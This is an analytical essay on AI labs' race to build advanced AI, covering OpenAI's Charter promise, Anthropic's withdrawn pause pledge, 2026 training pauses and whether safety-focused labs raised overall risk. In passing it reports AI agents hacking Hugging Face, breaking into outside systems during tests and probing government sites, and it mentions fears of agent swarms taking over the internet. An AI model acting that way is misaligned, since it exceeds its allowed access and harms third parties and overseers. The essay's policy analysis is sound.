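That is the argument for building first, as an employee heard it from his colleagues. Coxon rejected it because he didn't think they had ruled out the alternatives. He wrote that trying to solve alignment at top speed should require extraordinary confidence that there is no better course, and that a private company shouldn't take such a gamble on everyone's behalf. He thought agreements between American labs to slow down had become more feasible since OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face. Preventing a global race might require a greater sacrifice, such as a temporary ban on making models more capable.

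Coxon told Mills (2026), in *Scoop*, that he hadn't seen Anthropic compromise safety to keep up with competitors, but that pressure to race would force a company to cut corners in future. He also said that what sometimes felt like excessive paranoia about OpenAI and China helped people justify pushing ahead. In the entry model, a lab with that paranoia would underestimate r, its rivals' chance of getting alignment right, and so overestimate the good it does by competing.

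He had been at Anthropic for only four months, so most of what he knew about frontier labs came from OpenAI. But he left two months before any of his Anthropic shares would have vested, which makes it hard to accuse him of warning people for money. He did keep his OpenAI shares. When a Stanford professor later asked him why, he called them "blood money" and said that he liked money, according to NDTV's *I Like Money, Bro*.

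Evan Hubinger replied publicly the next day. He leads the team at Anthropic that looks for ways its alignment methods could fail, and he has been a fellow at MIRI. He agreed with Coxon that people at the company earnestly believed AI could kill all humans, and he put the chance at more than 10 per cent within the next decade. In the same reply, which Hindustan Times also quotes, he said the company's efforts were sincere but admitted that it had no plan yet for aligning a superintelligence and wasn't clearly on track to find one.

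Hubinger added that he thought the risk from present models was low. He was more worried about superintelligence arising from AI that improves itself, which he said was happening faster than the company had expected. He had drawn the same distinction in *Alignment remains a hard, unsolved problem* (2025), which he adapted from a document for his colleagues and posted under the name evhub. It called most current models pretty well aligned but said he remained very worried about future ones. *Putting up Bumpers* is limited in a way that fits this distinction, since it offers a method for systems at about human level but only expresses hope about what comes after.

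How Hubinger's admission fits the 2023 statement is less clear. Anthropic had said it should act as though it might be in a pessimistic scenario until it had enough evidence that it wasn't. Having no plan for superintelligence doesn't prove that alignment is nearly impossible, but it is no reason to relax that assumption. Speaking so openly is arguably a way of sounding the alarm, though the company kept building AI in the meantime.

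Stanciuc (2026), in *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives*, sees the situation as a trap rather than hypocrisy. Everyone involved seems to think the danger is real, but nobody thinks they can stop alone, because that would leave the frontier to whoever worries least. This is a reasonable description of Anthropic's position, though it assumes the company can only continue or stop alone.

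MPR News' *Anthropic researcher resigns with warning about the dangers of AI development* (2026) reports that Anthropic didn't immediately comment, but had recently said it was acting to "prioritize safety over speed when the two are in tension". Amodei responded on CNN after publishing an essay that called for the industry to slow down together. According to Hindustan Times' *Could AI kill humans?*, he agreed with Coxon much more than he disagreed. He said Coxon had called Anthropic the most responsible company and had been criticising the whole industry for moving too fast.

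That summary is generous, since the posts accused both companies of acting irresponsibly, but it has some basis. insider.gr's *«Η AI θα σκοτώσει όλους τους ανθρώπους»* reports that Coxon thought Anthropic's efforts were sincere, but that without government intervention or a joint slowdown, no company could responsibly build AI that surpasses people.

Amodei also disliked quoting a single probability of disaster, because it makes the outcome seem a matter of chance. He preferred to say that the risk is very low if people take the right path and higher if they don't. This is compatible with Hubinger's estimate. For example, a 70 per cent chance of taking a path with a 2 per cent risk and a 30 per cent chance of taking one with a 30 per cent risk give an overall risk of about 10 per cent. But Amodei's version draws attention to the choice of path, in which his own company has a large say.

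He thought companies, and to some extent countries, should work together. But he warned that if "we go too slow", the wrong people would end up in charge of the technology, as Mint's *'World has to work together...'* also reports. This fear is about who controls AI, and it applies even if alignment turns out to be easy, so it is closer to the fear that led Musk and Altman to start OpenAI than to a fear of having only one try at alignment.

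By then Coxon, Hubinger and Amodei agreed that superintelligence might kill everyone, and Coxon and Amodei wanted the leading labs to slow down together. The remaining dispute was over what a worried person should do before such a slowdown. Later that autumn, Coxon told the Stanford audience he wasn't sure that leaving had been right, since he might have had more influence by staying to do safety research, and that he might go back.

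## Promises to stop racing, and what became of them

A developer that races only for safety should be able to say in advance when it would stop. OpenAI promised to stop competing with a careful rival that was about to build advanced AI, and Anthropic promised to pause if its models became more dangerous than its safeguards could handle. To judge such a promise, one has to know what triggers it, who decides whether that has happened, and what the company does when keeping the promise starts to look against its interests.

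### OpenAI's promise to step aside

OpenAI published its Charter in April 2018, according to Willison (2026). The Charter defined AGI as highly autonomous systems that outperform people at most economically valuable work. OpenAI worried that the last stage of AGI development might become a race that left no time for precautions. It promised that if a "value-aligned, safety-conscious project" came close to building AGI first, it would "stop competing with and start assisting this project". It left the details to case-by-case agreements, but said a typical trigger might be "a better-than-even chance of success in the next two years".

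If OpenAI kept this promise, the leading project would lose a close pursuer when it most needed time. But the promise applies only if the other project is ahead. Suppose OpenAI and three rivals are level, and each has a 60 per cent chance of building AGI within two years. Every rival passes the better-than-even test, but none is ahead of OpenAI, so OpenAI keeps racing. If "success" means finishing first, each lab has only a 25 per cent chance, and no rival passes the test at all. The promise clearly applies only when one project has pulled well ahead, and by then OpenAI would give up little by stopping, since it was probably going to lose. In Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman's model, a leader takes more risks when it sees a rival close behind, so the promise has the least effect in the close races that are most dangerous.

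OpenAI also wrote in the Charter that it had to be "on the cutting edge of AI capabilities" to influence AGI's effect on society. As long as it stays there, it won't fall far enough behind to have to step aside.

The Charter doesn't name a judge, so presumably OpenAI would decide whether a rival was careful enough and had the right values. OpenAI's founders started the company because they didn't trust DeepMind with AGI. Herbst (2026) argues in *The Clause That Can't Fire* that the labs nearly always race because they fear each other. People with that fear are unlikely to certify a competitor as the right one to build AGI.

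Even a willing board might not be able to enforce the promise. OpenAI's non-profit board dismissed Altman in November 2023, but the company's employees and Microsoft, a major investor, got him reinstated, according to *Artificial Intelligence Developments in the Law*. A board that told those employees to stop work and help a rival would need both them and Microsoft to cooperate.

In 2023 OpenAI still cited the promise as one of the ways its structure gave it good incentives. In *AI progress and recommendations* (November 2025), it wrote about the whole field instead. It said that research could help the world decide whether everyone should slow down as AI approached the ability to improve itself, and that "obviously" nobody should deploy a superintelligence they couldn't align and control.

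In April 2026, *Our principles* (Altman, 2026) set out a new list of principles that leaves out the Charter's promise to step aside. *OpenAI just changed its principles. Here's what's changing* (Desmarais, 2026) pointed out the omission. Altman expects "periods" when OpenAI will have to work with governments, international agencies and other AGI projects to solve serious safety problems before going further. This is an improvement because it could apply when several labs are equally advanced, but it has no trigger. Altman doesn't mention the Charter, and OpenAI left it on its website, so the old promise may formally still stand.

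At the launch of OpenAI's newest model on 3 September 2026, Greg Brockman welcomed reporters to "the AGI era", according to Cyprus Mail. If he was right, the race had reached the stage the promise was written for.

### Anthropic's promise to pause

Anthropic's promise was much more precise. The first version of its Responsible Scaling Policy (Anthropic, 2023), which took effect on 19 September 2023, sorted models into AI Safety Levels (ASLs), loosely based on the levels that laboratories use for dangerous germs. A model reached ASL-3 if it would substantially increase the risk of catastrophic misuse, or if it succeeded at half of a set of tasks that test whether an AI could copy itself and survive without help. Each level required safeguards, and Anthropic promised to "pause the scaling and/or delay the deployment of new models" whenever it couldn't provide them in time.

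Anthropic promised to test a model each time the effective computing power used to train it grew fourfold, and at least every three months. It tried to set the warning threshold so that a model reaching it would still need about six times more computing power to become dangerous. This margin was meant to prevent a model from going from safe to dangerous between two tests. If a model reached the threshold before the safeguards were ready, staff would stop training and check for a false alarm. If the warning was real, training would wait until the safeguards were ready. If the model was already dangerous, they would lock it down and consider deleting it. Anthropic also promised to manage its finances so that it could afford a pause.

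Anthropic's promises did not depend on what rivals did, except in an "extreme emergency", such as a rogue state about to cause a global catastrophe. But Anthropic judged its own compliance. A member of staff, the Responsible Scaling Officer, reported to the board and to the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a separate body that helps choose the board. The board could change the policy after consulting the trust.

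Anthropic soon widened the exception to its pledge. *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by Williams and Freund for the research group GovAI, explains that the second version of the policy allowed Anthropic to lower its safeguards if another developer passed, or was about to pass, a dangerous threshold without equivalent protection. This condition, which appeared in a footnote, made the pledge depend on what rivals did.

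For a while the policy worked as Anthropic had hoped. In May 2025 the company could no longer show that its newest models were below ASL-3 for chemical and biological weapons, so it switched on the ASL-3 safeguards, including filters that block dangerous questions and answers. OpenAI and Google DeepMind had adopted broadly similar policies within months of the first version.

The next levels would have been much harder to meet. Holden Karnofsky, who had criticised the Singularity Institute's plans in 2012, joined Anthropic full-time in January 2025 and led the rewrite of its policy. Karnofsky (2026) writes in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that people generally understood the higher levels to require protection against government-backed thieves. The company's leaders saw a reasonable chance of reaching those levels within two years. He saw no plausible way to have the protection ready by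 then without a pause that might last years, or security so strict that it had the same effect.

### Why Anthropic withdrew the pledge

Anthropic dropped the pledge on 24 February 2026, in version 3.0 of the policy. Anthropic (2026) blamed several circumstances. It had expected clear thresholds, but once its models passed most of the quick biology tests, it could no longer argue that the risk was low and still couldn't show that it was high. Longer laboratory trials didn't settle the question, partly because more powerful models were available by the time they finished. The US government had also lost interest in regulating AI for safety. No single company could implement some of the safeguards, and RAND says the highest security standard it proposed is "currently not possible". Anthropic also mentioned "heightened competition" in a statement quoted in Firstpost's *Anthropic no longer bound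 by its own AI safety pauses*.

In *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, thezvi quotes the new policy's more general argument against stopping alone. If one developer paused while others carried on without strong safeguards, the result could be "a world that is less safe".

Karnofsky adds a reason less flattering to the company. Everyone knew that if Anthropic declared a threshold crossed, it would have to slow down or stop. He felt "an enormous amount of pressure" to find that the models weren't capable enough to count, or that the safeguards were on track. He doesn't think the company made any unreasonable calls, but he wanted the pressure gone. When a company decides for itself whether its pledge has been triggered, a tougher penalty makes that decision less reliable. One remedy is to have someone else decide, but Anthropic mostly removed the penalty, though it now has outsiders review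 some of its risk assessments.

Anthropic has replaced the pledge with a list of nonbinding safety goals and a report, published every three to six months, on how dangerous its models are. It promises to keep its ASL-3 protections whatever other companies do. Williams and Freund say it will adopt stronger ones only if others do or if it has a clear lead. *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* points out that this leaves out the most likely situation, in which Anthropic has a strong, less careful competitor and no significant lead. OpenAI's promise had the same gap, because it promised to stop only if it was clearly behind. Anthropic might stop if it was clearly ahead, but neither company has said what it would do in a close race.

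In the comments on *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, one critic wrote that Anthropic employees had said more than a dozen times that the policy bound the company, and had presented it as the firm commitment, in contrast to vaguer talk of not pushing AI forward. The same critic argued that a company hasn't committed to anything if it can change the commitment whenever it likes. Another said that people had chosen careers relying on the promise. Karnofsky replied that his own essays on such policies had always allowed for escape clauses, and that he had seen few specifics about who promised what to whom.

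His defence works better for him than for Anthropic. In *Responsible Capability Scaling*, written for the British government in 2023, Anthropic said it was adopting the policy "unilaterally" and called the pause commitment perhaps the policy's most notable aspect. Karnofsky himself accepts that Anthropic is responsible for the impression it gave. The policy has also been easy to change. By July 2026 it had reached its ninth version, according to the changelog in Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), although some of the changes were only clarifications.

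Anthropic could have kept the pledge and openly invoked the exception when needed. METR, which developed the idea of these policies with Karnofsky in 2023, had proposed that a company doing this should tell its staff, its board and the authorities that its work was no longer safe. Karnofsky now expects that nobody would be alarmed, and that other companies would learn they could drop such promises as soon as they became inconvenient. Those companies could also learn this from version 3.0, as Williams and Freund fear. After their initial dismay, Williams and Freund decided it was better for Anthropic to be honest about what it would do than to leave in place a promise it would break. But they write that if the problem is that no company can act alone, Anthropic should be pushing harder for regulation than it is.

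Some commenters were blunter. Karnofsky had agreed that "we can't leave this up to the companies", and one of them wished he hadn't put this two-thirds of the way down a very long post. Another noted that Amodei, and Karnofsky through his wife, would become billionaires when Anthropic went public.

I don't think the withdrawal proves bad faith. Anthropic announced it before any threshold forced a choice, which is better than quietly adjusting the tests. But it also means nobody found out whether the company would have paused.

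### Stopping alone and stopping together

A company can promise to pause regardless of what others do, or to pause if its rivals do too. One or more governments can also make everyone pause. The entry model shows why someone might oppose a company pausing alone but want governments to make everyone pause.

Suppose two labs are equally likely to finish first, and failure can't be undone. The more careful lab has a 0.40 chance of aligning its AI, or 0.50 if it pauses for more safety work. Its rival has a 0.30 chance and won't pause. If neither pauses, the chance of a good outcome is 0.5 × 0.40 + 0.5 × 0.30 = 0.35. If only the careful lab pauses, and its chance of finishing first drops to 0.1, the chance of a good outcome falls to 0.1 × 0.50 + 0.9 × 0.30 = 0.32. If a law makes both pause, and each lab's chance of aligning its AI rises by 0.10, the chance of a good outcome is 0.5 × 0.50 + 0.5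 × 0.40 = 0.45.

So the careful lab does good by asking for a law, but does harm if it stops alone. If the lab believes there is only one try at alignment, the stakes are higher, and it has more reason to want the law but also more reason not to let a worse developer make the attempt. Yudkowsky also wants a law, because he thinks no smaller measure would work.

The argument against stopping alone is fragile, though. If the two labs are equally safe, at 0.30, and a pause makes the first one 0.10 safer, pausing alone raises the chance of a good outcome slightly, from 0.30 to 0.31. Pausing alone can also help if the rival slows down once nobody is chasing it. In the original example, the rival's chance of success needs to rise only from 0.30 to 0.34 for pausing alone to give the better chance of a good outcome, about 0.36. A lab that refuses to stop alone is therefore relying on its own opinion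 that it is safer, and on a guess that its rivals wouldn't slow down at all.

Karnofsky guesses that some companies not far behind would see a rival's pause as "an opportunity rather than a warning", so he doesn't think the labs are in a prisoner's dilemma that a little trust could solve. If he is right, a lab's promise to stop if the others do would also fail, because the others wouldn't all stop. Such a promise can fail even among companies that all want to stop, if each waits for another to go first or can't check that the others have stopped. A law would also apply to companies that don't want to stop. But a lab that asks for a law gives up nothing until the law passes, so a company that only wanted to keep selling AI could make the same request.

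### What the labs did in 2026

In June 2026 Anthropic said that the world needed a way to slow or pause AI development. Three days earlier, it had filed confidential papers to sell shares to the public, according to Hindustan Times' *How the Clash Between Money and Safety Created a Monumental Crisis*, a reprint of a *Wall Street Journal* report. Less than a week after Anthropic's statement, Altman and OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, wrote that there should ultimately be a global body that could help slow AI down if necessary. OpenAI announced its own filing the same day.

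Both companies paused some work that summer, after OpenAI's agents hacked Hugging Face and Anthropic found that its models had broken into outside systems during tests. In *Path to Astra* (2026), OpenAI describes stopping some of its reinforcement learning for two weeks and holding back its largest planned training run until 28 August. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) describes a halt to outside cybersecurity tests and a pause of several weeks in its riskier kinds of training. Each company decided for itself when to stop and resume, and neither was carrying out an earlier promise. Anthropic had withdrawn its pledge six months before, so a company can evidently pause without one. The pauses were short and partial, and they don't show what either company would do if stopping meant falling behind in the race.

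OpenAI released Astra within a week of restarting the large training run, though Pachocki told reporters that it was getting harder to understand exactly what such models could do. A few days later, according to Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race*, he wrote that no lab had solved alignment and monitoring well enough "to continue responsibly scaling at maximum speed for much longer". That same week, his colleagues celebrated an AI's solution to a famous mathematical problem. They had set the AI to work after seeing rumours that Anthropic had already solved such a problem.

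On 12 September, four days after Jacob Coxon's resignation, Amodei published "We Must Pace the Frontier". He feared that within six to twelve months a swarm of AI agents might be able to take over the entire internet. According to ANI's *Sam Altman, Elon Musk endorse Dario Amodei's suggestion to slow pace of AI development...* (2026), he proposed putting independent evaluators inside the labs, coordinating the industry's pace, and seeking cooperation between countries. Anthropic committed only to the evaluators. This is consistent with its reasons for dropping the pledge, since a company loses much less ground by letting evaluators in than by stopping.

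Within a day, the heads of four leading labs, Amodei, Altman, Hassabis and Musk, had said that development should slow down. Amodei had promised to give evaluators access and Altman had promised to match that commitment, but nobody had promised to build more slowly.

Mark Zuckerberg disagreed, writing that each lab should set its own pace and that the prospect of being sued gave it a strong incentive to prevent harm. His argument is reasonable for most of the harm AI might do, but it doesn't apply to a failure that nobody survives, because no one would be left to sue.

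The government didn't want to impose a slowdown either. President Trump called the alarm about AI a "hoax" and said that slowing down would only help China. His Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, had already said that America couldn't pause "because the Chinese won't pause". The labs wanted the government to slow everyone down because they said they couldn't leave the race on their own, and Bessent said the same of America. Neither he nor the labs had much evidence of how their rivals would respond to an offer to slow down. Cyprus Mail reports that Chinese state media accused Amodei of Cold War tactics, but also that China was proposing security assessments and outside testing for its own developers.

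OpenAI gave up more in its next pause. In late September it stopped training its latest models and said it would resume only when it was confident of having better safeguards, according to the Associated Press report *OpenAI Pauses Training of Latest Models After Agents Probed Government Sites...* (2026). It also shelved the successor to Astra planned for October, Reuters reported in *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* (2026). For a company preparing to sell shares, this is much better evidence of sincerity than an essay. But OpenAI made the decision alone and can reverse it without anyone else's agreement.

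On 29 September Trump and the heads of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed a White House accord. NDTV Profit's *'Robust Internal Control'* (2026) describes the accord as an agreement on internal controls and outside auditors, which Trump considers "morally binding" but no court can enforce. Neither measure limits how fast a company may build AI. Two weeks earlier, the campaigner Max Tegmark had said the labs' leaders were moving in the right direction but needed to push harder to make their voluntary commitments legally binding.

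Whether they do push is probably the best available test of their sincerity. Alex Bores, a New York legislator, told his followers on X that technology companies often say one thing and pay lobbyists to do the opposite. He pointed to OpenAI's efforts to weaken or defeat proposals for compulsory outside audits in Massachusetts and other states. OpenAI says it is working on safeguards that no government yet requires, such as a formal policy for reporting serious incidents. Sceptics quoted by the *Journal* suspect that OpenAI and Anthropic have financial reasons to delay their share sales and are presenting them as concern for safety. That is hard to believe of some staff, at least. Drake Thomas, who works on safety at Anthropic, wrote that he would give up all his shares "in a heartbeat" for a 1 per cent better chance of survival. But even a company full of people like him can face pressure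 to hurry from investors, customers and rivals.

Anthropic tightened its own rules again on 9 October, when it cut all its internal evaluations off from the live internet until it could show that its monitoring worked. According to an Axios report from the same day, described by Herbst, executives at Anthropic, OpenAI and other companies were privately planning for a public revolt after an AI catastrophe, most likely a cyberattack that shut down banking, power or water. They reportedly believed that no regulation could pass yet, and wanted to shape the rules that politicians would turn to afterwards. OpenAI said its exercises covered many scenarios and treated none as inevitable, and Anthropic declined to comment. If the report is accurate, these executives expect a serious failure that serves as a warning and leaves a government able to respond, though they may still think that a later failure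 would be final.

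## Whether the safety-minded labs raised the overall risk

DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic may have brought advanced AI closer and made the competition to build it fiercer, but they may also have made it safer than other developers would have. Judging whether they raised the overall risk requires comparing what happened with a history in which nobody founded them. There is more evidence about speed than about safety, because companies often say publicly that they are moving faster.

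### ChatGPT and Google's response

OpenAI released ChatGPT on 30 November 2022, perhaps four months earlier than it would have without a rival. According to a Reuters report of June 2026, reprinted by Inside Retail, the company had considered launching a chat assistant alongside GPT-4 in March 2023. In mid-November Altman heard rumours that Anthropic had a chatbot, and he told staff to produce one as fast as they could. One of Reuters' sources remembered the message as "we got to ship this in two weeks".

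Anthropic did have a chatbot, the first Claude, which it was holding back for safety research. If the report is right, OpenAI hurried anyway, because it was reacting to the chatbot's existence and couldn't know how long Anthropic would wait to release it.

*Forbes* gave a different account in February 2023, which Willison (2025) quotes. OpenAI had shelved its chatbot in autumn 2022 to work on tools for particular fields. It returned to the chatbot in November, after those tools failed to catch on internally and while Stable Diffusion, an image generator, was exciting the rest of the industry. "None of us were that enamored by it," Greg Brockman told *Forbes*. Both accounts could be true, since a company with nothing better to release could also have feared that a rival would go first. But Brockman spoke on the record within months, while Reuters relied on unnamed people more than three years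 later, when the two companies were competing for investors.

The launch had a much larger effect on Google. According to *Sam Altman declares ‘Code Red’ as Google’s Gemini surges* (Goldman, 2025), Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, declared a "code red" and warned that ChatGPT could threaten the company's search business. The Decoder, citing Bloomberg, reported that Google would have to add generative AI within a few months to every major service with more than a billion users. Hassabis responded to ChatGPT by saying "This is war" (Fortune, 2026). In April 2023 Google merged DeepMind with its other main AI group, Google Brain, and put him in charge. Pichai said the merger would "significantly accelerate our progress in AI" (Fortune, 2023).

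Pichai has since said that Google's chatbot wasn't ready when ChatGPT appeared. It still had many problems, and he didn't think people would have accepted it from Google. Goldman notes that some problems remained a year later, when Google released its first Gemini model and had to apologise for inaccurate images and text. Its AI search summaries then told people to eat glue and rocks. This is fairly good evidence that competition lowered Google's standard for releasing a product. But these mistakes were embarrassing and correctable, so they don't show that Google would also risk a catastrophe.

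### Money, researchers and new competitors

Two months before ChatGPT's release, Altman told OpenAI's board in an email that one of the company's plans would help "discourage others from releasing similarly-powerful models" and make it harder for new efforts to raise money. Willison quotes the email, which became public in the Musk trial. ChatGPT had the opposite effect, encouraging others to release similar models and making it easier for new efforts to raise money. Few investors had wanted to hear about AGI in 2010, but by June 2026 OpenAI and Anthropic were both preparing to sell shares at valuations near $1 trillion. DW's *Why Anthropic has the edge over OpenAI in IPO race* (2026) reports that each hoped to use the money to outpace the other in building superintelligence.

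The labs have also produced many of their own competitors. People who left OpenAI founded Anthropic, SSI and xAI, and OpenAI's former chief technology officer, Mira Murati, started Thinking Machines. Goldman writes that dozens of OpenAI's top researchers have gone to Murati's company or to Meta's superintelligence lab. The Indian Express' *How Anthropic leapfrogged arch rival OpenAI to a near-$1 trillion valuation* describes a small circle of scientists who keep recruiting from each other's labs.

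When researchers leave a lab to start a new company, the number of people working on AI stays the same, but the new company needs its own customers and investors, and the other companies have one more rival. If the people who leave are the ones most worried about safety, the old lab also loses its internal critics. In the entry model, losing them would lower r, the existing developer's chance of success, in addition to the harm from hurrying.

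The companies also copy each other's research priorities. According to the Reuters report, Amodei moved researchers to "reasoning" models, which work through a problem before answering, around late 2024 after he saw OpenAI's early success with them. When Anthropic's coding tool became popular a year later, OpenAI put more resources into its own. In December 2025 Altman declared a code red because of Google's latest Gemini model. His memo reportedly delayed other projects, including advertising, so a lab can speed up by putting off work other than safety.

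### Did the warnings advertise AI?

On 3 February 2023, Altman wrote on Twitter that in his opinion Yudkowsky had "done more to accelerate AGI than anyone else" (reproduced in the newsletter Smoking Robot, 2023). Altman wrote that Yudkowsky had interested "many of us" in AGI, had helped DeepMind get funding when hardly anyone took the idea seriously, and had been critical to the decision to start OpenAI.

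The claim about DeepMind is mostly true, since Yudkowsky introduced Hassabis to Peter Thiel, although Hassabis might have found the money anyway. Altman was in a position to know why he started OpenAI, but his 2015 proposal to Musk was about Google, and the emails that followed repeatedly mention DeepMind. Yudkowsky may have influenced the decision to start OpenAI indirectly, by helping DeepMind and by persuading people whose advice Altman took.

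The claim that he did more than anyone else is harder to believe. Google's researchers invented the transformer, the design behind modern large language models, and Altman ran the company that had just put Google on code red. Altman also had an interest in sharing the responsibility, particularly with a critic who, two months earlier, had more or less accused him and his peers of bringing about the end of humanity. The post may not have been a reproach, because later that month Altman made his own case for an early AGI.

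The broader criticism is that anyone who says a machine could take over the world is also telling ambitious people how much power it might give them. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, for example, agreed with those who warned about AI's power and concluded in a 2024 essay that America had to stay ahead. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum quote his prediction that superintelligence will bring "a decisive economic and military advantage", and his view that the survival of the free world depends on the race.

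Warnings probably did most to speed up AI when the field was small and one investor or founder could make a large difference. After 2022 anyone could try a chatbot, which was more persuasive than reading an essay. The warnings also helped create the field of alignment research. In an AI Impacts essay on slowing down AI, Katja Grace credits Yudkowsky, the philosopher Nick Bostrom and other early writers with persuading many people, including her, to worry about AI. She adds that many people in the AI safety community have gone to work on making AI more capable, and that some run companies that do this.

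### Whether somebody else would have built it

If Google, Meta or a Chinese company would have built equally capable systems at about the same time, the safety-minded labs did little harm by going first. Google had the researchers, the computers and the transformer. Pichai has said that "in a different world" Google would probably have launched a chatbot "maybe a few months down the line". But he was talking about one product, and he had good reason not to suggest that Google needed pressure from competitors.

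A chatbot also requires a large enough model, which someone has to train first. OpenAI had spent years on that work, while DeepMind, the other obvious candidate to lead the field, reportedly underestimated around 2019 how much scaling up models would help. Without OpenAI, the delay might therefore have been longer than Pichai's few months.

Following can be much easier than leading, and Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum give several reasons why. Each further gain takes the leader more computing power and data, while a follower can train its model on the answers of the leader's model, a technique called distillation. A determined government could also steal the model, since no leading lab can yet keep out the best-equipped spies. People who think the labs made little difference often point to how quickly rivals catch up, as several did with OpenAI's language models, but a company that stays six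 months behind by copying the leader might take years to get there by itself.

This also weakens the claim that China would have built the same systems anyway. In a 2025 analysis that Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum cite, Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh found that neither public rhetoric nor the available evidence on investment supported the idea that China was racing to AGI. Chinese developers have shown that they can follow closely, but this doesn't establish that they would have led.

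Better chips would have made large models cheaper no matter who built them, but chip improvements account for only part of the growth in computing power. In 2023, Anthropic forecast thousandfold growth in five years. If the price of computing halves every two years, cheaper chips account for growth of about 5.7 times over that period. The remaining factor of nearly 180 has to come from companies spending more. With a constant budget, the same thousandfold growth would take about twenty years.

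So the timing depends heavily on when somebody decides to spend that much, and GPT-3 and ChatGPT gave companies strong reasons to do it. A developer that started five years later could recover some of the lost time, because the same money would buy 5.7 times as much computing power. At the pace Anthropic forecast, that would save about fifteen months, leaving a delay of nearly four years. Better algorithms could shorten the delay further, though there might have been fewer of them without the labs.

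The hardest thing to estimate is when another company would have made the same bet. Google could afford to do so within a year or two of OpenAI, but worries about what chatbots would do to its search business could have delayed it much longer. The evidence is consistent with the labs having sped up the arrival of today's systems by anywhere from a few months to several years.

### What the labs did for safety

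OpenAI and DeepMind jointly developed perhaps the most widely adopted method for making AI behave well. In a 2017 paper, Paul Christiano, Shane Legg, Dario Amodei and others trained AI systems by asking people which of two short clips showed better behaviour. OpenAI later used the approach, called reinforcement learning from human feedback, to make language models follow instructions and refuse some harmful requests. Other companies now do the same.

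The method also made language models pleasant enough for ordinary people to use, and ChatGPT depended on it, so the same research made chatbots safer and helped start the rush to build them. According to Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum, experts expect most current alignment methods, including this one, to work only up to a certain level of capability. If the experts are right, the method makes models safer today but may stop working before the first critical try.

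Risk policies like Anthropic's also spread. At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, sixteen companies, including Meta, xAI and the Chinese developer Zhipu AI, promised to publish their own. Published policies make it easier for outsiders to see what a company considers dangerous. They are weaker evidence that any company will stop development, since Anthropic has dropped the strictest part of its original policy.

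Much of the labs' other safety work is testing models for dangerous abilities and hidden aims. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum use a simple model by Joe Carlsmith to explain when such tests help. A developer can safely handle AI up to some level of capability, which Carlsmith calls its safety range. Safety research raises that level, while other research makes the developer's AI more capable. Tests can warn the developer that its AI is about to leave the safety range, but the warning helps only if the developer can then stop or slow down, which is harder in a race.

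Racing also cuts the time available for research. If AI develops twice as fast, researchers have half as long to study each generation of models before a more capable one replaces it, so they learn less from it unless they also work faster. This weakens the argument that safety researchers need frontier models, because the race that produces those models also shortens the time for studying them.

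The training pauses of 2026 are one sign that developers can hold back, and OpenAI's handling of GPT-5.6 is another. Axios' *Google DeepMind's Demis Hassabis calls for U.S.-led global AI watchdog* (2026) reports that OpenAI at first restricted the model to partners vetted by the American government. It released the model to the public in July, after negotiations and testing with the Commerce Department. By then, Hassabis and Amodei had both called for compulsory regulation, and Amodei had proposed an agency like the one that oversees aviation, with the power to block unsafe models. A government may take such calls more seriously from people who run leading labs than from outsiders. But the benefit depends on the American government acting, and so far it has preferred voluntary measures.

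Hassabis has also argued that competition encourages safety. In Axios' *DeepMind CEO "surprised" OpenAI moved so fast on ads* (2026), he says commercial pressure is "actually driving the right type of behavior" because business customers demand stronger guarantees about safety, security and their data. He thinks this could be practice for handling the greater risks of more autonomous AI. Eleven months earlier, he had said that AI gets harder to keep safe as its development becomes more of a race (Axios' *Google's Hassabis warns of AI race's hazards* (2025)).

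He may be right both times, since customers reward the kinds of safety they can see. A bank will complain if an AI leaks its records, but it can't tell whether a more capable successor would resist correction, and it has little reason to pay for research on that.

The labs' efforts have probably made current models safer. It is much less clear that they have raised the chance of aligning a superintelligence, and Evan Hubinger's admission that Anthropic has no plan yet for doing so is not encouraging.

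### Grace's case for slowing down

In a December 2022 essay for AI Impacts, Grace criticised people who feared AI for hardly considering whether to slow it down. She thought they judged the options by different standards, greeting enormous difficulties in alignment with enthusiasm but treating the difficulty of getting people to cooperate as a reason not to try.

Grace also disputed the idea that nobody can hold back a valuable technology. American regulators banned human trials of vaccines against strep A from the 1970s to the 2000s, although the infection was killing 500,000 people a year worldwide. Countries have avoided, without a treaty, cloning people or editing their genes, and China imprisoned a scientist who edited the genes of babies. Technologies can also be delayed without a ban. Alexander Fleming noticed in 1928 that a mould killed bacteria, but nobody seriously tried to turn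 it into a drug until 1939.

These examples show that economic pressure is weaker than people often assume, but AI is a harder case. Human cloning never had a trillion-dollar industry behind it. AI also makes money for its developers well before it becomes dangerous enough to threaten them, so stopping at that point means giving up income they already have.

She also argued that AI may not be an arms race. In her simplest model of an arms race, each side loses 1 by building, and a side that builds alone takes 10 from the other. She then supposes that building AI destroys everything, so both sides lose 10, and finally that it does so half the time. The table gives the resulting payoffs.

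| | Ordinary arms race | Building is always fatal | Building is fatal half the time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neither builds | 0 each | 0 each | 0 each |
| One builds | 9 for the builder, −10 for the other | −11 for the builder, −10 for the other | −1 for the builder, −10 for the other |
| Both build | −1 each | −11 each | −6 each |

In an ordinary arms race, each side does better to build whatever the other does. If building is always fatal, neither should build. If it is fatal half the time, each side should do whatever it expects the other to do. With these payoffs, once the chance that building is fatal exceeds 45 per cent, a side should hold back if its rival does. Above 90 per cent, it should hold back even if its rival builds.

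Many people who run AI labs think the danger is much lower than 45 per cent. But these numbers are based on extinction being no worse than losing to the rival. If extinction is more than eight times as bad as losing, holding back is still the better response to a rival who holds back, even at a 10 per cent danger. A developer that believes a failure would be final can therefore have a strong reason to hold back, provided it expects others to do the same. If the rival builds anyway, the severity of extinction cancels out, as it did in Tan's model.

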